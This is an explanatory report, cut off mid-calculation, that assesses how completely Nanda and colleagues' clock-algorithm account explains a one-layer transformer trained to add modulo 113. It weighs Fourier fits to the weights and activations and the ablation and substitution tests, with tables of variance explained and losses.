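# How completely the grokked modular addition network has been explained

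## The task, the network and the claimed algorithm

The grokked modular addition network is a small neural network that has learned from examples to add two whole numbers modulo a prime. Researchers study it in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out, from a trained network's weights and internal signals, what procedure the network carries out. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported that they had done this in full for modular addition. The problem has since become "a standard testbed for toy interpretability research", as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) puts it.

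### The task and the network

Addition modulo P means adding two numbers from 0 to P − 1 and subtracting P if the total is P or more, as on a clock face with P hours. Modulo 12, 10 + 3 = 1, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Modulo 113, 60 + 70 = 17. The networks in these experiments receive each number as a separate symbol, not as digits, and nothing in the input indicates that 61 follows 60. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared the task to a Sudoku, because the network is given part of a square table of sums and has to fill in the rest.

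Power and colleagues also gave the name grokking to a pattern they saw on such tables, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later, often abruptly, becomes accurate on data outside it. In their most dramatic example, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost every training entry right in under 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the other half before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get those entries right.

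Nanda and colleagues saw the delay when they trained on 30% to 50% of the table. With 60% or more, the network generalised straight away, and with 20% or less, it had still not generalised when training ended. Their networks also needed some pressure towards simpler solutions, usually weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Not every network that groks needs this, since Power and colleagues ran their division example without weight decay. The completeness question concerns the network at the end of training, which answers correctly on pairs outside its training data and so must contain something other than a table of memorised answers.

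Power and colleagues used a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Nanda built a simpler version so that he could examine its parameters closely (Quanta Magazine, 2024). It has one layer, and P is 113. The input is three symbols (a, b and an equals sign), and the network gives its answer at the equals sign's position. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into 128 numbers. Four attention heads then copy information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, each mixing the two in proportions that depend on a and b. Each of the 512 neurons in the next layer, the MLP layer, takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers now at the equals sign and applies the ReLU function, which changes negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Two final matrices convert the 512 results into 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer.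 The network's prediction is the answer with the highest score.

Since nothing nonlinear stands between those two last matrices, Nanda and colleagues multiply them into one, the neuron-logit map W_L. A bypass also carries the output of the attention heads around the neurons and straight to the scores, but its contribution is small enough that they leave it out. What remains is

scores(a, b) ≈ W_L × (activations of the 512 neurons on a and b).

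There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, using every pair at every step, for 40,000 steps with a weight decay of 1. The network has roughly 227,000 weights, more than enough to memorise the training pairs. It soon answered all of them correctly, and after about 10,000 steps its accuracy on the other 70% of inputs rose to nearly 100%. Others have since copied the configuration. *Grokking on modular addition*, a set of training runs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a "Nanda-style reference run" with the same dimensions and also reports circular embeddings in the networks it covers.

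### The Fourier basis

The claimed algorithm works with waves, and the discrete Fourier transform is the tool that makes them visible. Take any quantity inside the network that depends on one input number a. It amounts to a list of 113 values, one for each possible a. The transform rewrites the list as a constant plus a weighted sum of 112 waves, 56 cosines and 56 sines:

cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113 and k = 1, 2, …, 56.

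The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave makes over 113 steps. Frequencies above 56 add nothing new, because k and 113 − k give the same cosine and, apart from its sign, the same sine. The rewriting loses no information because it is only a change of axes. A quantity that depends on both inputs becomes a weighted sum of 12,769 products, each multiplying one such function of a (a wave or the constant) by one of b.

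Every function on the table can be written as a sum of waves, so finding such a description is not evidence of anything. For example, a perfect lookup table, which scores the right answer 1 and every other answer 0, is the equally weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over all 56 frequencies, up to a constant and a scale factor. A description that needed only a few waves would be surprising.

When Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix, only six of the 56 frequencies had any appreciable size. The later parts of the network made significant use of only five, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call the key frequencies. These five numbers are not special, since four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, each ended up with three or four key frequencies, mostly different ones.

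The claimed algorithm uses only a small part of the space of possible functions. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) states that, for a general modulus p, the functions of a and b that depend only on their sum and average to zero form a space of p − 1 dimensions. For p = 113, that is 112 of the 12,768 dimensions in the space of all zero-average functions of a and b. Five frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, span ten of these 112.

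### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call their algorithm Fourier multiplication. The more common name, the clock algorithm, comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), where the pizza is a variant whose scores also depend on the difference a − b. For a given frequency k, each number a from 0 to 112 sits on a circle at the angle w_k a, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. The sum wraps around automatically, because 113 steps of size w_k make exactly k full turns, which puts a + b and a + b − 113 at the same point. But the network represents each point by its cosine and sine, so it has to add the angles using those coordinates. The claimed procedure is as follows.

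1. Embed each input: turn a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b into cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b), for every key frequency.
2. Combine them with the addition identities of school trigonometry. With A for the angle w_k a and B for the angle w_k b, these are
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
   and A + B is the angle w_k(a+b), the position of the sum on the circle.
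3. For each possible answer c, rotate back by the angle of c:
   cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c)
4. Add up the results over the key frequencies, each with its own weight, to get the score of c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens here only when c equals a + b modulo 113, whatever the frequency, so the right answer gets the highest score.

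Embedding is easy for the network because each symbol has its own column in the embedding matrix, which training can set to any values, including sines and cosines. Rotating back by c is also easy, since cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers for each answer that W_L can store, and the final sum is part of the same matrix product. The addition identities are harder because they require products of two quantities that both vary with the input, which no linear operation can compute. Nanda and colleagues place this step in the attention and MLP layers together. An attention head does multiply, since it scales information from the inputs by proportions that also depend on the inputs, but a ReLU neuron does not, and the four steps don't explain how 512 of these neurons help to produce a trigonometric identity.

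The network needs several frequencies because a single one would give the right answer the highest score by only a small margin. At frequency 14, each step along the number line is 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps make 112/113 of a turn and end almost back at the start. An answer that is wrong by 8 therefore gets a cosine of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same eight steps make about 2.48 turns and end nearly opposite the start, with a cosine of −0.990. Adding the two cosines gives the wrong answer a score of 0.008 and the right answer a score of 2.

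An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 on these two waves but −0.65 on the wave of frequency 52 (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, apparently by mistake). If all five cosines have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 away on either side, score 2.59.

The size of this margin matters because the network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. A score gap of 15 makes the right answer about three million times as probable as the runner-up. Frequency 14 alone would need a multiplier of nearly 10,000 to produce that gap, while the five frequencies together need a multiplier of about 6. Weight decay penalizes large multipliers.

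### Four demands on an explanation

Nanda and colleagues write in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". This report examines that claim, which is still current. Nguyen (2026) repeats it almost word for word in *The Discrete-Log Clock* as background to a study of modular multiplication. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trains networks with unconventional learning rules and uses the fit to waves in a + b − c as one of its checks on what the networks have learned.

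Later papers treat the matter as less settled. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a study of a simpler network without attention, opens with the question of how a trained network uses its Fourier features to carry out the addition precisely. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that the 2023 analysis describes the MLP layer's inputs and outputs but leaves the layer itself a black box. Lawrence Chan is an author of both the 2023 analysis and the 2024 paper criticizing it.

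Some of the disagreement turns on what "fully" applies to. In the abstract it applies to the algorithm, and one can know an algorithm to the last step without knowing how a particular machine executes it, or what else the machine does besides. A reader who takes the sentence to mean that somebody has accounted for the whole network is reading a much stronger claim. It helps to separate four things that one might ask of a complete explanation:

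1. It fits the internals: the weights and activations have the form that the algorithm predicts.
2. The network still works when one keeps only the explained part and discards the rest.
3. It accounts for how each layer computes its output, as well as for what that output is.
4. It predicts the network's behaviour on every input without anyone having to run them all.

Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee the others. A formula may closely fit activations that have no effect on the answer, so a good fit must be backed by a test that removes or replaces parts of the network. If the network still adds correctly when a layer's output is replaced with the idealised waves, the waves are good enough for the task, but the replacement doesn't show how the layer produced them. For the clock algorithm, this leaves open how the network carries out the addition identities, the only step that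 needs multiplication.

Yip and colleagues argue that an explanation of the network should make it possible to predict its behaviour without running every input, even though a computer can run all 12,769 in moments. Anyone can describe a layer by evaluating it on every input, even a layer that nobody has studied, so they count such a description as "zero understanding" of the layer's inner workings. For the MLP layer of the 113-number network, evaluation on all inputs takes on the order of 12,769 × 512 × 128 operations, or about 840 million. A check that went through the weights once and the inputs once would take on the order of 80,000. Yip and colleagues measure understanding by how much computation it takes to verify an interpretation on all inputs, because an interpretation that takes less computation to verify can leave fewer details unexplained.

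## How closely sines and cosines fit the weights and activations

The clock algorithm predicts waves in a and in b in the embedding, waves in a + b in the output of the MLP layer, and waves in a + b − c in the scores. The most direct check is to fit waves of the predicted kind to the network's numbers at each stage and measure how much the fit leaves unexplained.

### Measuring a fit

The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, which some papers call R²:

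FVE = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a value in the network, ŷ is the formula's value for it, and ȳ is the average of all the y. The sums run over every input and, for the scores, also over every possible answer. A perfect formula has an FVE of 100%, and one that does no better than always predicting ȳ has an FVE of 0. FVE uses squared errors, so the errors can be noticeable even when the FVE is high. At an FVE of 95%, the typical error is about 22% (the square root of 0.05) of the typical variation, and at 85% it is about 39%.

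Subtracting the average matters because a ReLU neuron is never negative, so its average is positive, and without the subtraction a formula would seem to fit better just for having the right average. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, subtract it for this reason. They also remove any constant shared by all the scores on an input, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhong and colleagues rescale both the scores and the formula to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 before comparing them. If the correlation between the two is r, the FVE is then 2r − 1, whereas a formula with a freely fitted multiplier gets r². A correlation of 0.7 gives 40% by the first method and 49% by the second, so percentages from different papers are only roughly comparable.

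### From the embedding to the scores

For the embedding, with its six sizeable frequencies, a percentage is available from Chughtai and colleagues, who trained four more transformers of the same design on addition modulo 113. The key frequencies accounted for between 90% and 98% of the embedding. (Two of the three authors had also worked on the original analysis, so this is a replication from inside the same group.)

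The attention heads come next. Well under 1% of a head's attention goes to the equals sign itself, and the head splits the rest between a and b as follows. It has in effect a table with one number for each of the 113 symbols. It takes the entry for a, subtracts the entry for b, and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. Nanda and colleagues found that a single wave explains between 92.4% and 99.1% of the variance in each head's table. The differences run from about −5 to 5, a range over which a sigmoid bends a good deal, and yet a straight line explains 97.5% of the variance in its output. Put together, the proportion of attention that goes to a is approximately

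0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)),

with one frequency and one pair of coefficients per head. The FVE of this formula is between 97.9% and 99.1% for the four heads, whose frequencies are 35, 42, 52 and 42.

The two heads with frequency 42 have nearly opposite coefficients and copy nearly the same information, so their variations cancel and together they pass on all five key frequencies at greater strength. Of the other two heads, one multiplies waves of frequency 35 and the other multiplies waves of frequency 52. If that is right, attention supplies the products in the addition identities for frequencies 35 and 52, and the ReLU neurons must supply them for 14, 41 and 42.

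For each of the 512 neurons, Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations on all 12,769 inputs with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency, w_k. The polynomial has nine terms: a constant, the cosine and sine of w_k a, the cosine and sine of w_k b, and the four products of a sine or cosine of w_k a with a sine or cosine of w_k b. It explains more than 85% of the variance in 433 neurons, or 84.6% of them. These fits are not due to chance, since nine terms fitted to 12,769 random numbers would on average explain less than 0.1% of the variance.

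The neurons' output weights also follow their frequencies. For example, each of the 44 fitted neurons with frequency 14 has 113 weights in W_L, one per answer c, and the only sizeable waves in those weights are cos(w_14 c) and sin(w_14 c). Sines and cosines fit W_L as a whole more closely than any other part of the network. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, nearly reproduce it. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted these ten, the norm of what remained (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was under 0.55% of the norm of W_L.

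Each of the ten waves in W_L has a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron. Multiplying the activations by these numbers and summing gives one quantity for each input. If the network uses the clock algorithm, this quantity should be a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)) or sin(w_k(a+b)). For the cosine of frequency 52, the largest term is the product of the two sines, with a coefficient of −65.5, and the next largest is the product of the two cosines, with a coefficient of 60.5. To combine into an exact multiple of cos(w_52(a+b)), the two coefficients would have to be equal in size and opposite in sign. Nanda and colleagues replaced the whole quantity with 63.0 cos(w_52(a+b)), which explains 97.4% of its variance. The mismatch between 60.5 and 65.5 adds a small wave in a − b, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance, so most of the missing 2.6% must come from smaller terms. Across the ten waves,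 the fraction of variance explained ranges from 93.2% to 98.2%.

A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w_k(a+b−c)), fitted to the network's 113³ (about 1.44 million) scores, explains 95% of their variance with only five adjustable weights. The other 5% could still matter if it changed which answer scores highest. If the five weights were equal, the formula would score the right answer above the next highest by 2.41 times the weight, while the typical error would be about 0.36 times the weight. Errors of that size would rarely change the answer if they were spread evenly, but the 95% figure is an average over all the scores, so it doesn't show whether they are.

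### The same fits in other networks

These figures come from one network. Nanda and colleagues trained four others the same way from different starting weights, and in those the 30 directions in W_L fit at 92.7% to 99.3%. Chughtai and colleagues found that the cosine formula explained 95.2% to 97.9% of the variance of the scores in their four transformers. They also trained four networks without attention on the same task. Each used 10 to 15 key frequencies, and the formula explained 92.7% to 98.1% of the variance of their scores.

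The fits vary more when the training conditions change. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 networks that generalised under other conditions. The table below gives the lowest and highest FVE in each group. In the last column, the FVE for each network is an average over its directions in W_L.

| Condition | Networks | FVE of the scores | Average FVE of the W_L directions |
|---|---|---|---|
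| 40% to 90% of pairs used for training | 6 | 63.9–99.0% | 83.3–98.9% |
| Two layers | 5 | 84.0–91.8% | 71.9–95.2% |
| P = 53 | 5 | 88.5–98.2% | 90.2–98.3% |
| P = 109 | 5 | 95.2–98.5% | 94.7–98.1% |
| Dropout 0.2 | 3 | 71.3–74.2% | 65.0–71.4% |
| Dropout 0.5 | 3 | 86.1–89.4% | 85.6–88.9% |

Six of these networks used dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off each neuron at random during training with the stated probability. Nanda and colleagues report that every network in the table exceeds 99.95% test accuracy except those with dropout 0.2, which reach about 99.6%. That can't be quite right for the two-layer networks, since Nanda and colleagues list their average accuracy as 99.6% in another table.

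In the network trained on 40% of the pairs, the W_L directions have an average FVE of 83.3% with a standard deviation of 26 points, which means at least one of them fits badly. The formula still explains 94.9% of the variance of that network's scores, so any such direction presumably contributes little to them.

Other groups have fitted the neurons' inputs, the values before the ReLU function, which should be close to a single wave in a plus a single wave in b. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks to add modulo 59, with attention fixed in equal proportions. In most neurons, a single frequency explained over 90% of the variance of the input. A neuron's main frequency should also be the same in its input and output weights. This held for every neuron in 100 of the networks (leaving aside neurons whose largest component was a constant), and for all but a few neurons in another 27. In the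 remaining 24 networks, the frequencies differed in ten or more neurons. Much of what Yip and colleagues then report covers only the 100 networks without mismatches, about two thirds of those they trained.

The fit also depends on the network's width and depth. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, fitted single waves to neuron inputs in networks of one to four layers, with and without attention, for prime and composite moduli. The waves fitted the first layer closely in every case. In narrow layers, some neurons had a weaker second frequency, which faded as the layers got wider. In transformers with more than one layer, the simple form failed for later neurons, because their inputs already include waves in a + b, which some of them combine with waves in a and b alone.

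### Where the weak fits fall short

Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network they trained with weight decay that generalised uses "some variation of the Fourier multiplication algorithm". That description fits one of these networks only loosely, because its score FVE is 63.9%. This network trained on 80% of the pairs and has only two listed key frequencies, 38 and 41. Its W_L directions at those frequencies fit at 94.1% on average, not much worse than in the main network, so most of the shortfall must lie outside those two frequencies. Dividing 63.9 by 94.1 suggests that roughly a third of the variance of the scores belongs to neither.

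Some of that third could be harmless, such as a shift common to all 113 scores, but it is unlikely to be random noise. With two equally weighted cosines at frequencies 38 and 41, the right answer scores 2 and answers 3 away score 1.85, a lead of 0.15, while the typical size of the unexplained part is about 0.75. Random errors that large would outweigh that lead, yet the network gets more than 99.95% of unseen pairs right. Two cosines would also need a multiplier of about 100 to produce a score gap of 15, compared with about 6 for the main network's five cosines, and weight decay penalizes such large multipliers. The most likely explanation is that the network uses frequencies missing from the list. Nanda and colleagues list the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients" in W_L, a criterion that requires judgement.

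In the networks with dropout 0.2, the poor fit is instead in the W_L directions, which fit at only 65% to 71%, so the waves at the listed frequencies are themselves impure. Each of these networks has eight or nine key frequencies, and their embeddings are also spread over many frequencies. The embeddings have a Gini coefficient of about 0.2, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks without dropout, where 0 means all frequencies are equally large and values close to 1 mean a few frequencies make up nearly all of the total.

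Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks are worse at the task, that they needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation. Two of the networks with dropout 0.5 are evidence against the first two suggestions as general explanations. They reached a test loss below 10⁻⁸, better than the main network's 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, yet their embeddings are still spread out (Gini coefficients of about 0.25), and their score fits are 86% and 89%. The need for redundancy looks like the better explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it.

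Work on permutations suggests that weak fits should be taken seriously. Chughtai and colleagues generalised the clock algorithm to other operations, including the composition of permutations, where the network has to work out the result of one rearrangement of five objects followed by another. In four networks without attention, the generalised formula explained between 39% and 85% of the variance of the scores. They still claimed to understand the important algorithms, and attributed the unexplained variance to the ReLU neurons, which can only approximate multiplication and so let other terms leak into the scores. But McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets (equal-sized blocks into which the set of permutations divides). If this is right, the low percentages were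 a sign that the formula described the wrong algorithm. Fits for addition modulo 113 are usually well above 90%, so there is much less reason for the same doubt.

### What a close fit leaves open

Even if the clock formula explains 80–90% of the variance in the scores, that is weaker evidence for the clock algorithm than it seems. In the pizza variant, each cosine is also multiplied by |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, and the clock formula would still explain 8/π², or 81%, of the variance in scores of exactly that form.

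The neuron fits need even more caution, because variance is a poor guide to importance. In the eight networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, waves in a + b, the only ones that the clock algorithm passes on to the scores, made up just 12% to 18% of the variance of the neurons' activations. Most of the rest consists of waves in a alone or b alone, neither of which carries information about the sum. The weights in W_L combine the neurons so that these larger parts nearly cancel, which is how the waves in a + b can make up over 93% of what W_L reads out.

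A neuron can pass the 85% threshold easily. If a ReLU neuron's only input is cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b), the nine-term polynomial explains about 96% of the variance of its output. Waves in a alone and b alone account for 74 percentage points, the wave in a + b for 11, and a wave in a − b, which the clock algorithm does not use, for another 11. The fit would be about as good for any neuron with a clean input at one frequency. The count of 433 is therefore good evidence that a single frequency dominates in most neurons, but much weaker evidence that those neurons carry out the addition identities.

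The threshold for counting a neuron as explained is a choice, and a stricter one would exclude more than 79 neurons. A neuron just above the current threshold can have a typical error of almost 39% of its variation. Neurons below it may still be important. When Nanda and colleagues replaced each of the other 433 neurons with its polynomial, the loss rose by only 3%, but they left the 79 unchanged.

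The fits also estimate some values that an explanation should predict. The clock algorithm doesn't determine the five weights in the score formula, so least squares sets them to minimize the error. Each neuron's polynomial has nine coefficients, nearly 3,900 across the 433 neurons, and can fit a wave in a − b as easily as one in a + b. The fits to the W_L directions are stricter because each allows only one multiplier and one wave. They are the best evidence from curve fitting that the MLP layer outputs cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). But they are computed from the layer's final output, so they would be the same whatever process inside the layer made the waves in a and b cancel.

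## What happens when parts of the network are removed or replaced

A network could contain waves that match the clock algorithm closely and still produce its answers in some other way. To rule this out, Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and checked how well it could still add. In some tests they removed a component (ablation), and in others they replaced it with an idealised version (substitution).

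The experiments measured performance by the loss. For a single pair of numbers, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The network's loss is the average over many pairs. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of ln 113, or 4.73. The trained network has a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99999976 for the right answer.

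An average loss this low means that the network gets every pair right. If it got a pair wrong, p would be below one half and the loss on that pair would be at least ln 2, or 0.69, but the losses on all 12,769 pairs add up to only about 0.003. For the same reason, any altered network with a loss below 10⁻⁶ still gets every pair right, so these networks differ only in how confident they are.

### Removing frequencies from the scores

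To remove a frequency from the scores, Nanda and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record its 113 scores for each. Every possible answer c then has its own 113 × 113 table of scores, with a row for each a and a column for each b.
2. Apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform to each table, which rewrites it as a weighted sum of 12,769 products.
3. Set the weights of the unwanted products to zero.
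4. Reverse the transform, which gives a new table of scores for each answer.
5. Convert the new scores into probabilities and calculate the loss.

The addition identities express waves in a + b at frequency k in terms of four products, each a cosine or sine of w_k a times a cosine or sine of w_k b. Five key frequencies give 20 products, and Nanda and colleagues found that only these 20 had any appreciable size in the scores.

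Two measures build on this procedure. The restricted loss is the loss when only the constant and these 20 products remain. The excluded loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are removed, calculated on the training pairs. It is meant to separate memorisation from the clock algorithm. A memorised table should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing a few should do little harm, whereas a network that uses the clock algorithm should lose nearly all of its performance.

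The excluded and restricted losses both change well before the network's accuracy on unseen pairs does. Up to about step 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together while the restricted loss stays high, as expected if the network is memorising. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses hardly move, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall. So the network comes to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. The test loss drops only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removes the remaining memorised answers.

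A low restricted loss is easier to achieve than it looks, because the transform uses the scores on all pairs at once, and the filtered scores for one pair therefore depend on the network's scores for other pairs. Keeping only waves in a + b amounts to averaging over the 113 pairs that have the same sum and then filtering the result, and averaging can correct mistakes.

A lookup table that gives the right answer a score of M on 30% of the pairs, and sets every other score to 0, contains no information about the other 70%. But filtering its scores down to the five key frequencies puts the right answer first on almost every pair, with a score of about 3% of M. With scores that small, the loss would stay fairly close to that of guessing unless M were enormous. This is a good reason to use loss rather than accuracy after filtering, and it means the trained network's very low restricted loss can't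 come from averaging alone.

### The tests on the main network

The table lists the main tests that Nanda and colleagues ran on the 113-number network. Two of them treat the 512 activations on an input as a point in a 512-dimensional space. W_L uses a list of weights to extract each of its ten waves from the activations, and each list is a direction in that space. Projecting the activations onto these ten directions discards their components in all other directions.

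| Change | What remains of the changed part | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their polynomials | Nine terms per replaced neuron; the other 79 neurons are untouched | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Strip each neuron down to waves in a + b | cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Project the activations onto the ten directions | Whatever the neurons put into those directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
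| Project the activations onto the complement | The other 502 dimensions | 5.27 |
| Remove non-key frequencies from the scores | 40 of the 12,769 products | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with the cosine formula | Five fitted weights | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the sigmoid in attention with a straight line | A linear version of each head's attention | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Set the bypass around the MLP layer to zero | Nothing; the scores depend on the neurons alone | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ |

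Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the scores one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not raise it.

The result holds in the four other networks trained from different random starting weights. Removing all the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70% to 74%, from 2.05–2.33 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.55–0.62 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 70% in the main network.

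The network does better with part of the scores discarded, apparently because that part acts as noise that narrows the right answer's lead. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a study of how training produces these waves, treats projections and ablations of this kind as "strong evidence" that the Fourier components matter for generalisation. That seems right, but some of these tests show much more than others.

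### How much each replacement shows

The two tests on the neurons are the most informative, because the rest of the network runs on the substituted values. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons with polynomials, the original W_L converted the results into scores almost as well as before. This shows that the network doesn't need the parts of those neurons that the polynomials miss, but not that its performance comes from the waves in a + b, since each polynomial also contains waves in a alone, in b alone and in a − b.

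One test removes everything from the neurons' activations except the waves in a + b, and the loss falls by 77%. In comparable networks these waves make up only 12% to 18% of the variance of the activations, so the test probably discards more than four fifths of that variance. Of all the tests, this one gives the best evidence that the answers depend on cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). It doesn't show how the ReLU function produces those waves, because the experimenters, not the network, extracted them from the activations.

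The role of the 79 poorly fitted neurons is less clear. The polynomial test leaves them unchanged, so any of them could still be essential. Nanda and colleagues say the stricter test applies to "each neuron", but they don't say whether that includes the 79.

Removing a small share of neurons can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. *Grokking Can Be Steered* deleted neurons from networks that add modulo 31 and have 256 neurons in their first hidden layer. In networks trained in the usual way, deleting the 62% of neurons with the smallest outgoing weights left test accuracy above 90%, but deleting about 23 neurons, chosen one by one to do the most damage, brought it below 50%. The 79 neurons are 15% of their layer, but we can't judge their importance from that share alone. Setting them to zero, or to their averages, would show how much the network depends on them.

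The projection onto ten directions is weaker evidence than its two dramatic numbers make it seem. The ten waves account for all but 0.55% of W_L, so the scores depend almost entirely on those ten directions. The scores were therefore bound to stay much the same when only those directions were kept, and to be destroyed when they were removed. Within the ten directions, between 2% and 7% of the variance is not the predicted wave, and the projection keeps all of it.

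Replacing the scores with the cosine formula gives the lowest loss in the table, but here too the method largely determined the result in advance. A weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) is highest only at the correct answer, provided that no weight is negative, so its accuracy would be 100% whatever the network had learned. The loss depends only on the sizes of the five fitted weights. Because the formula itself does the addition, the low loss shows only that the network's scores contain enough of the clock formula to answer confidently.

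Filtering the scores has a similar weakness, since a low restricted loss is compatible with both the clock and pizza algorithms. Suppose a network's scores followed the pizza formula exactly. The formula's extra factor, |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, averages 2/π over the possible differences, and the factor's other components turn into products outside the set of 20. Filtering would remove those products and leave scores that match the clock formula exactly, at about 64% of their original size.

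Nanda and colleagues keep the constant and 20 products when they compute the restricted loss, but 40 products in the test in the table. They don't list the 40, but the number would fit eight per key frequency: the four products of two waves, plus the single waves cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b). So 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ may not be exactly the restricted loss as they define it.

Replacing the sigmoid in the attention calculation with the best-fitting straight line lowered the loss by 12%, so the sigmoid's bend is not necessary for the network's performance.

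Each row of the table changes only one part of the trained network. Replacements that are harmless separately could still do harm when combined, because small errors in one layer carry into the next. A network with linear attention, idealised neurons and no bypass at the same time would be a much better test of the whole explanation.

### Setting a part to zero or to its average

The results also depend on what replaces the removed part. Setting it to zero is simplest, but the rest of the network may never have received that value. The alternative is to set it to its average over all inputs, which removes only the variation between inputs.

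When Nanda and colleagues set the output of all the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3. Without the heads, no information about a and b reaches the equals sign, so the network gives the same scores on every input. The lowest loss a network can get with fixed scores is 4.73, which is the loss from guessing. The other 20 or so comes from the fixed scores being extreme.

A bypass around the attention heads also adds the equals sign's own embedding to their output. Setting this bypass to zero raised the loss to 19.1. The equals sign is the same on every input, so the bypass carries no information about a or b, but it supplies a constant offset that the neurons have learned to rely on. Replacing the bypass with its average would leave the loss unchanged at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. How important a component appears can therefore depend on the method used to remove it.

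*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a similar case. In some of its networks, 20 to 50 neurons were active on every input and added a constant offset to all the scores. Setting these neurons to zero had large effects on the scores, but replacing each with its average changed the test accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Replacing the bypass around the MLP layer, which Nanda and colleagues leave out of their analysis, raises the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ with averages, so the choice between the two matters less here. Most of the rise therefore comes from the part of the bypass that varies with the input, which means the network does make some use of it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the increase is significant, but they argue that one can ignore it because the starting loss is so small and the accuracy doesn't change.

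That argument also applies to most of their other networks, though better to some than to others. The table gives group averages before and after they set the MLP bypass to its average.

| Networks | Loss before | Loss after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other shares of training data | 1.83 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.74 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% | 100% |
| P = 109 | 1.94 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% | 100% |
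| P = 53 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| Two layers | 0.0197 | 0.0463 | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Dropout 0.2 | 0.215 | 0.205 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Dropout 0.5 | 0.00468 | 0.0036 | 100% | 100% |

In the two-layer networks, the share of wrong answers rises from 0.4% to 1.3%. An explanation that leaves out the bypass would miss most of why those networks get the additional pairs right. In the networks trained with dropout, however, the bypass is slightly harmful.

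### Loss recovered, and why it saturates

Is a rise from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ large or small? The loss has nearly quadrupled, but it is still tiny. Researchers often express such results as the loss recovered, which places the altered network on a scale from a baseline to the full network:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_altered) / (L_baseline − L_full)

With guessing as the baseline, L_baseline is 4.73. For the network without its MLP bypass, the result is

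(4.73 − 0.000000912) / (4.73 − 0.000000241) ≈ 0.99999986,

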